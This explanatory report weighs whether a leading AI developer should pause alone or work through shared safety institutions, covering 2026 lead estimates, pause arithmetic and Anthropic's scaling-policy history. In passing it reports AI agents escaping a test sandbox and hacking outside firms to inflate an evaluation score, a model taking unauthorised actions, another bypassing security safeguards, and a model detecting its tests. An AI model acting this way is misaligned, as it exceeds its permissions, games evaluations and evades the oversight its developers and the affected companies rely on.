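# When a Leading AI Developer Should Act Alone and When It Should Work Through Shared Safety Institutions

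## What the choice is and who faces it

Companies and states at the front of AI development have to decide how far to act alone on safety and how far to work through institutions they share with their rivals. For example, a company may have just trained the world's most capable model. The company's tests have turned up behaviour it does not like, and its staff cannot show that the model is safe to release, or even to use inside the company. Rivals will have something as good within months. The company can decide alone whether to hold the model back or go ahead, or it can try to reach a decision with those rivals and with governments, which takes time and may fail.

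Something close to this happened at least twice in 2026. In April, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In July, its competitor OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes both episodes and explains that neither company found the next step easy because a developer that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors.

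The *leader*, or dominant developer, is the company or state whose AI systems are the most capable at a given time. Its *lead* is the time the nearest rival would need to match what the leader can do now. Which developer leads can change within weeks, as it does in late 2026.

### What a leader can do alone

The most obvious option is *unilateral restraint*, in which a leader delays training, release or internal use without waiting for rivals to do the same. How much the leader gives up depends on which of these it delays. After the July breach, OpenAI paused its own model training, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. A training pause delays whatever the company would have built next, whereas keeping a finished model from the public may delay very little.

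In June 2026, Anthropic released a model named Claude Fable, with safeguards that stopped customers from using it for frontier AI research, and withheld the more powerful Mythos from the public. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* describes how Anthropic's own researchers meanwhile used both models to automate much of their work on the next generation. The public was safer from whatever Mythos could do, but frontier development did not slow, and Anthropic's lead may well have grown. Some observers suspected that Anthropic intended to increase its lead, since a company far ahead can more easily pause later. The article warns that a company acting from real concern and a company entrenching itself would do much the same things here, and that outsiders have no good way to tell them apart.

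A leader gives up less by disclosing. It can publish what its model did in testing, as both companies did, and let governments and competitors draw their own conclusions. It can also let outsiders in to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to taking in *embedded evaluators* whether or not anyone else did the same. These are outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

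A leader can also choose *unilateral advance*, which means continuing, and using its lead, without the agreement of others. This isn't necessarily reckless, because a company that thinks its rivals are more careless may sincerely believe the world is better off if it develops the technology first.

A single company cannot put other measures in place by itself. A safety standard that one developer follows is only that developer's policy. A speed limit, meaning a cap on how fast capabilities may grow, is a unilateral delay if only one company observes it. The same is true of a shared stop rule, under which every developer would halt on some agreed finding, such as evidence that a model is evading its overseers. Amodei makes about the same distinction. He treats evaluators as a step Anthropic could take by itself, and common standards and limits on pace as needing the rest of the industry, some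 help from governments and, eventually, China.

### Joint bodies and what they can compel

A *joint body* is a shared safety institution that sets, checks or enforces rules for several developers. Examples include industry forums, common evaluators, regulators and treaty organisations. When a leading developer is deciding whether to rely on a joint body, the body's powers matter more than the common distinction between industry and governmental membership.

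Some institutions only pass information along. A minimal example is the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House has set up with China, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Each side can use it to learn that something has gone wrong on the other, but not to prevent it.

Other bodies test models. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give the US government early versions of their models so that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can assess them before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A test's findings may embarrass a company into waiting, but being able to test a model does not give a body the authority to block its release. How much a test reassures rivals also depends on whether they know what it measured. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington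 is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the leading companies met officials at the White House in August 2026 to clarify how the government would treat frontier models, and that the resulting rulebook stayed private, which annoyed smaller developers.

The strongest power is the power to block. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as the blogger thezvi described in *AI #173*. The episode shows what blocking looks like, though it involved one government acting against one company rather than rivals binding themselves. It also shows how much depends on the judgement of whoever holds the power. The administration's stated ground was a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. By thezvi's account, this amounted to asking Fable to fix some code, and other companies' models and Anthropic's own older ones easily identified the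 same weaknesses that Fable found. The models had been off for a week when he wrote. Transformer reported that OpenAI called that same month for an international organisation through which the world could slow frontier development when needed. This joint body, which is still only a proposal, would have something like the power to block.

### Why being in front changes the choice

Only the leading developer can delay the frontier by pausing alone, because if any other company pauses, the leader keeps advancing it. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and pauses for P months, while its nearest rival continues at the same pace. If P is smaller than L, the frontier advances P months later than it otherwise would have, and the leader resumes with a lead of L − P months. If P is larger than L, the rival reaches the leader's old level after L months. The pause then delays the frontier by only L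 months, and each additional month puts the leader further behind without adding to the delay.

So a lone pause can gain at most L, the length of the lead. This assumes that the rival's pace does not depend on the leader's, but it partly does. Developers can copy some of a stronger model's abilities by training their own model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this to American models in a targeted way. To the extent that the agencies are right, a leader that stopped releasing new models would slow its pursuers as well as itself, and the pause would gain somewhat more than L.

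The same dependence creates a problem for a leader that does not pause, because each advance it makes public gives followers something to copy and a reason to hurry. Amodei thinks the leading company can pull others towards good practice more strongly than anyone else can, but he accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that builds a lead to set an example therefore speeds up the field too, and whether the trade is a good one depends on how reliably others follow the example. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. Researchers use formal race models to examine whether that description is right.

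### How large leads are in late 2026

Among American companies they are small. A common yardstick is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, on which a research group that tracks AI progress combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. In October 2026 Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave these scores:

| Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 |
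| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 |

On these figures, there was no single leader, because Anthropic and OpenAI were tied, with Google three points behind. It is harder to say how much time three points represents. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points. At that rate, three points would be about six weeks. But Epoch also compared eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight months apart, and that rate would make three points about three months.

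Two new models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the top of the index in November (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The lead also changed on a second composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place with 65 points (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra was second and Gemini was third with 60 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

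These differences are too small to rely on heavily. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 on the Epoch index, while Mantell and Stewart give it 169. That three-point difference for a single model is as large as the gap between Google and the leader. Lee also found that the ranking depends on the subject. Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164. Software engineering is probably the most relevant ranking for a company worried about AI that builds better AI, and a company can lead in it while trailing overall.

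The gap between the United States and China is larger, and estimates of it vary more. Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In the spring of 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the most capable Chinese model to date, and estimated that it was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI may have a political agenda and that Artificial Analysis' index showed a fairly steady gap.

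By July, people were talking about China catching up in AI. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Then the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came third in Artificial Analysis' ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", which Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* summarised. That conclusion soon looked less convincing, as Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

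The autumn figures suggest that the trend reversed again. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model on cybersecurity, the Chinese GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the latest Chinese contender, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2. It suggested that a gap of three to six months might widen to nine as the United States tightened its rules on renting chips and American companies got better at blocking distillation. Some of the drop is due to a change Artificial Analysis had made to its methods shortly before.

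Part of this disagreement comes from how the gap is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 observes that companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an earlier American one. Matching it to the next model up or down gives the wrong gap, so scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both sides and compare those. Most 2026 estimates fall between three and nine months, and half a year is a reasonable middle.

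With these numbers, the arithmetic above gives very different results depending on who the leader is. In October, a pause by Anthropic alone would have gained roughly no time, because OpenAI was level with it. A pause by both would have gained the length of their lead over Google, between six weeks and three months. A pause by every American developer would have gained the length of their lead over China, at least several months. The United States has far more time available for a pause than any of its companies, but only the government, or an agreement among the companies, could use it.

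Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe the choice at that level. In one of their scenarios, the US government races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. In another, countries build the technical and legal means to halt frontier AI together, and eventually use them. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled AI to end in human extinction, favour the halt. They rate the national project as having a low risk of misuse but high risks of war, loss of control over AI and lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are their own judgement, but one difficulty they list for the project is factual, namely that the country has to keep its lead.

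All the scores above describe models that outsiders can test, but companies also have stronger models that they haven't released to the public. Anthropic used Mythos internally while the public had Fable. OpenAI has restricted GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers, PYMNTS reported. No one knows whether the true leads are longer or shorter than the public scores suggest, because that depends on what each rival is also keeping back. A company could therefore pause because it wrongly believes it is ahead.

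### Four views

There are four main views on the choice, and some people hold more than one. Amodei's essays argue that the leader should restrain itself first because its example and its openness to inspection will lead others to follow. A more guarded view is that a leader should promise restraint only if its rivals are far behind or are restrained too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, now includes this kind of *conditional commitment*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, favors pressing ahead, and took Kimi K3 as proof that the United States must not let excessive regulation slow it down. The 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,200 AI company employees, argues that competition is too intense for any one company to slow down alone, and calls on Washington to back an international framework for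 deciding jointly to slow down.

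## The case for the leader restraining itself first

People who want a leader to hold back first mostly accept that pausing alone gains little time when leads are as short as they are in late 2026. They argue that restraint has another benefit, because rivals and governments may behave differently after a leading company gives something up.

### What a leader could gain by going first

A leader can use its lead for safety work, but this helps only if there is useful work to do. Amodei argued in September 2026 that there now is. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, AI models could not act coherently as agents, or deceive or hack to any significant degree. Studying them would have taught researchers little about *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can find out why. Amodei thinks that if developers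 spent an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also thinks there is little time left, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm of agents that escaped from OpenAI in July could take over the entire internet.

Restraint by one company may also show others that it is possible. Developers often say that competition leaves them no room to slow down, and a company that slows down and stays in business is evidence against that. Restraint may remove an excuse for weakening safeguards, too. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A leader that keeps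 its safeguards gives OpenAI no grounds to use that clause, though a careless release by another competitor could still provide them.

A warning is also more believable when the company issuing it gives up revenue or its lead, because a company that did not believe the warning would have little reason to accept the loss. Without such a loss, outsiders have good reason to doubt a chief executive who calls a model dangerous while selling it, since AI companies profit when people think their products are powerful.

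In June 2026 this reasoning led some critics to propose that Anthropic pause on its own. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who head internal research and policy at Anthropic, had called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models. They were worried about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic held that it could not usefully stop alone, since less cautious developers would carry on. The critics replied that it should stop anyway, for perhaps three months, while putting all its resources into safety and letting outsiders confirm that it had stopped. It would also say publicly that it saw a significant risk of building something uncontrollable, and ask the other developers to join.

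These critics thought the pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be enormous, since the heads of both had said they would stop if others did. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers might ignore the call, but they were unlikely to catch up much in three months. Governments that had taken notice of Mythos would have a second reason to act. The commercial damage might be smaller than it looked, because Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for every legal purpose seemed to have helped its business more than it hurt.

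The main objection was that a company can pause only once, because if Anthropic stopped, learned little and started again, people would take its next warning less seriously. Holding back Mythos had worked because the danger was specific and other companies could reduce it by patching their software. The danger of losing control of AI is more general, and nobody could fix it in three months. A pause might also do more good later, when more researchers at rival companies shared the worry.

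By September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). According to the Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*, he also said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but that he considered broader interventions necessary. In *An Alien Mind*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes these interventions to include international coordination to enforce formal safety bars.

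OpenAI was not slowing down that week. Three days before Pachocki's essay, it had released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. On the day of the essay, it reported that its AI agents were working 3.1 workdays for each human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

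### The Race to the Top

Amodei calls his theory of how restraint spreads the *Race to the Top*, and says it led to the founding of Anthropic. Under this theory, restraint can spread without a dramatic pause.

When a company adopts a responsible practice that its rivals lack, some researchers and engineers choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he reports, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them. Customers and the media sometimes create the same pressure. The company also publishes its safety methods, which rivals can adopt instead of inventing their own, and its risk analyses, which help the public oversee the industry. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Rivals don't have to sign an agreement or care about safety,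 as long as they want the same people and customers.

Amodei stresses that this strategy is different from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But the distinction is harder to keep in practice, because the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and a leading company also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy overall.

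Mowshowitz is less convinced. He argues that when a company races to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to set an example, it leads others to copy both the racing and the example. If the example is still not good enough to make superintelligence safe, the trade is a bad one. He also notes Amodei's concession that the Race to the Top partly works from second place, which weakens the case for taking the risk of being first. And he suspects that the recruiting signal is partly false, because applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which leads rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Even so, he thinks the effects are usually good.

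The theory seems most plausible for practices that attract staff and customers and cost fairly little. It seems less plausible for slowing down. 80,000 Hours points out that in every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. These are largely the same market forces that Amodei relies on, but they mostly discourage slowing down.

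### The holding back of Mythos

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos is the best evidence that one company's restraint can influence others. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* describes how Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners in April 2026, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, through Project Glasswing. The aim was to let them fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz could think of only one earlier model that its developer had at first kept from the public entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019.

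Amodei gave more detail in October. He said that Anthropic had trained a "Mythos-level" model by February but opened it to the public only in June, once its safeguards against cyberattacks were ready, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路*, 2026). The June model was presumably Claude Fable, since Anthropic kept Mythos itself back. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) also puts the delay at four months. Amodei estimated that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, as quoted in Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*.

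Others responded quickly. Big Technology reported that the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve had warned major banks about the risks, and that OpenAI planned to offer its own cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners. By June, Amodei found many policymakers more open to action, and was encouraged that Anthropic's peers were coming round to positions it had argued for over several years. He is not a neutral judge of this, but OpenAI did later restrict GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers.

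It is less clear that the sacrifice itself persuaded people. Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become a new way of saying "most powerful", and whether Anthropic simply lacked the computing capacity to serve the public. Mowshowitz thought a bluff unlikely. Anthropic had publicly demonstrated numerous bugs, and the largest technology and security firms had joined the programme, so a false claim would have collapsed quickly. This is a good answer to the charge of bluffing, but it also means that the bugs themselves could have alarmed governments, whether or not Anthropic had given up any revenue.

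Anthropic also did not slow its own research, since its staff used Mythos while the public could not. Amodei gave his October account in reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who follows AI companies' safety conduct. Calvin had listed nine things he thought showed Anthropic only wanted to win the race to superintelligence, 凤凰网 reports. They included computing deals worth $500 billion and a secretly formed team to design Anthropic's own chips. Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had lost the company money or position. Both lists may well be accurate, because a company can give up revenue on one model while spending heavily to build the next.

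### Pauses, evaluators and the autumn measures

Both leading companies also stopped some training during the summer. OpenAI paused after the July breach. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 28 September, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

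So leading companies will stop for a few weeks when something goes wrong in their own systems. This doesn't show that either company stopped because the other had, and a pause didn't always settle the question that prompted it. 80,000 Hours recounts that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because Astra was so good at hacking. Outside testers then said they could not tell whether the model was safe, partly because about half the time it recognised that they were testing it, but OpenAI still released it.

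The clearest case of one company matching another is the pledge on embedded evaluators, which Amodei made for Anthropic on 12 September. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Altman soon committed OpenAI to letting in independent evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they supported Amodei's plan. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. This is roughly what the Race to the Top predicts, although by Mowshowitz's account neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has. However, hosting evaluators does not require a company to slow its training.

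On 30 November Amodei announced two measures that directly affect speed. One was a delay to *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", according to the announcement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety and security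 was not satisfactory by January.

Anthropic has delayed only one stage of work on its next model, although some headlines described this as a delay to the model itself. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a note that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some, but not all, of the lost time. Anthropic also kept releasing products. Tech Trenches notes that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out three weeks before the November one.

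The company has assigned part of its staff to the safety work that the delay was meant to allow. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Of the steps taken in 2026, this comes closest to giving up part of a lead to improve safety.

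The other measure is a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei concedes that this is much shorter than the 60 days or more he wants the law to require. He thinks it is still enough to prevent "the tightest version of the RSI loop", his term for a new model immediately starting to improve the next one. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which work is exempt, and that Amodei's essay mentions nobody who will check that Anthropic observes the wait.

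Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, and had warned there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches considers this good evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But investors did not treat the delay as a loss, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise can't be attributed to the essay. Still, the sacrifice would have been a stronger signal if it had lowered the share price.

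### How much time the steps gained

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used its model of how quickly AI will automate AI research to estimate the effects of the two November measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. That is perhaps a twentieth of the time Anthropic appears to give up. The effect is small largely because pretraining is only one part of AI development, and the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

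The 14-day wait sounds smaller but has a larger effect, because it applies again to each new model and the delays accumulate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. They explain that even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

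| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

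These figures come from a single model with wide uncertainty. The figures for the waits also assume that developers observe them throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, but Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment. If an equally advanced rival does not wait, the frontier will move at the rival's pace. Gould and Bostock observe that even on generous assumptions, the gain falls far short of the year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk.

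Judging the pretraining delay only by its effect on when capabilities arrive would be unfair, because Anthropic delayed mainly to make the model harder to steal and better aligned. Lifland also sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice for longer ones.

### Whether rivals slowed

There is little sign so far that they did. A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. They asked every frontier developer to agree with OpenAI that it would be better never to build superintelligence than to lose control of it. But as Tech Trenches points out, they gave no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra earlier that month. It is too early to tell whether anyone will copy the pretraining delay itself.

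A six-week delay is small compared with how much development at Anthropic has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent part of the autumn examining the company from inside. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. According to Tech Trenches, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

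Governments responded unevenly. President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports, and China's leadership dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The White House nevertheless later supported embedded evaluators and set up the incident hotline with China. The Chinese reaction to Pachocki shows why others may not follow a leader's example. 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu whose title means roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us", argues that a pursuer that slows down will never catch up. It describes international coordination, outside audits and mandatory standards as ways to fix the leaders' position in law. Anyone behind in the race has reason to suspect this, even if the leader is sincere.

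In 2026, other companies and governments copied the steps that required little sacrifice, such as admitting evaluators or limiting access to hacking tools. No one has clearly slowed down because a leader did. The June proposal remains untested, because no leader has yet stopped all work on capabilities and asked the others to join.

### When a lone pause is worth the risk

A short calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let L be the chance of a good outcome if the leader stays in front, R the chance if a rival takes over and P the chance if everyone pauses. (L and P are probabilities here, not months.) Let q be the chance that a pause by the leader triggers a general pause. If the leader pauses, the chance of a good outcome is qP + (1 − q)R. If it carries on, the chance is L. Pausing is therefore better when

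q > (L − R)/(P − R).

The numerator is what the world loses if the leader pauses and a rival overtakes it. The denominator is how much better a general pause would be than that outcome. The values below are illustrations, not estimates.

| L | R | P | Pause if the chance of a general pause exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 67% |

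People disagree about every input. The critics who wanted Anthropic to pause in June thought that L and R were close together. They argued that if alignment is easy enough for a sufficiently capable AI to solve, a less careful company will also solve it that way, since it too wants to keep control of its systems, and that if alignment is very hard, Anthropic will fail as well. This argument leaves out the cases in between, where care makes the difference, which are the cases Amodei's strategy is about. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggested odds of about 80 per cent if Anthropic proceeds quickly and 60 per cent if anyone else does, and concluded that stopping alone is a bad bet. The third row of the table uses those odds and assumes a P of 0.9.

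P depends on what a general pause would achieve. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is infeasible, and also undesirable because it would delay great benefits and he believes AI can be built safely. Someone who agrees will put P not far above L, as in the last row. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. On that view, a long general pause is worth a great deal, but a three-month pause is not.

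The evidence from 2026 bears mostly on q, and it is not encouraging. The calculation also overstates the case for pausing, because a general pause could happen even if the leader carries on. Some opponents of the June proposal thought Anthropic could do more to bring about a general pause by staying in the lead, because governments and other companies would then listen to it. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a general pause without the leader pausing first, the threshold in the first row rises from 33 to 40 per cent.

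In another respect it is too harsh, because it assumes that a leader that pauses alone always loses its place. A leader may keep its place if its pause is shorter than its lead. If it has an even chance of doing so in the first row's case, the outcome when nobody follows rises from 0.6 to 0.65, and the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Anthropic can't count on this while OpenAI is level with it, but the United States is several months ahead of China. Lifland's preferred plan would use that lead to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, while negotiators tried hard for an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

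## The case for restraint only on conditions

Lifland's plan would have the United States pause while it is ahead and resume if China keeps racing. Others would attach a similar condition to any promise to slow down, so that a leader commits to waiting only if its rivals are too far behind to take advantage or are being equally careful. Anthropic adopted this view in February 2026, when it rewrote its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which had previously appeared to promise more.

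### From a promise to pause to version 3.4

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, Anthropic defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

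The promise always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened the exception to let it lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, provided it also pressed the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that this made every commitment conditional in principle, but the exception was in a footnote and many readers took the promise to be binding.

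By early 2026 the thresholds were getting hard to apply. One threshold was a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to publish a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the duty to write the case and the promise to pause.

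Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still treated it as current on 12 November.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He pushed for version 3 for about a year, and he thinks an unconditional promise to pause was a mistake in the first place.

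One of Karnofsky's reasons is that the promise distorted Anthropic's assessment of its own models. If staff had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to protect the model's weights against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky believes that no company could do this within a couple of years without pausing, possibly for a long time, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Everyone assessing a model therefore knew that finding it had crossed one would do the company great damage. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure to find that models were below the thresholds. The February decision on Opus 4.6 was a subjective call, so this pressure could have influenced it.

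Karnofsky also thinks the promise set the wrong targets for safety work. Anthropic's earlier goal of stopping people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons was difficult but possible, and departments with other priorities cooperated because the company had publicly promised it. The next set of goals was so far out of reach that staff could only try long shots or keep making small improvements. He concludes that a promise drives work best when it is ambitious but achievable. A company can meet such a target and still leave the risk high, but he accepts this because he doesn't believe any voluntary policy can keep the risk low.

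Karnofsky's second reason is that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity, so he thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model of the race. If he is right, the leader's pause would help these companies without influencing them to slow down. Like some opponents of the June proposal, he thinks a leader may do more for a joint slowdown by staying ahead, because an offer to slow down together is most credible when it comes from the company in the lead.

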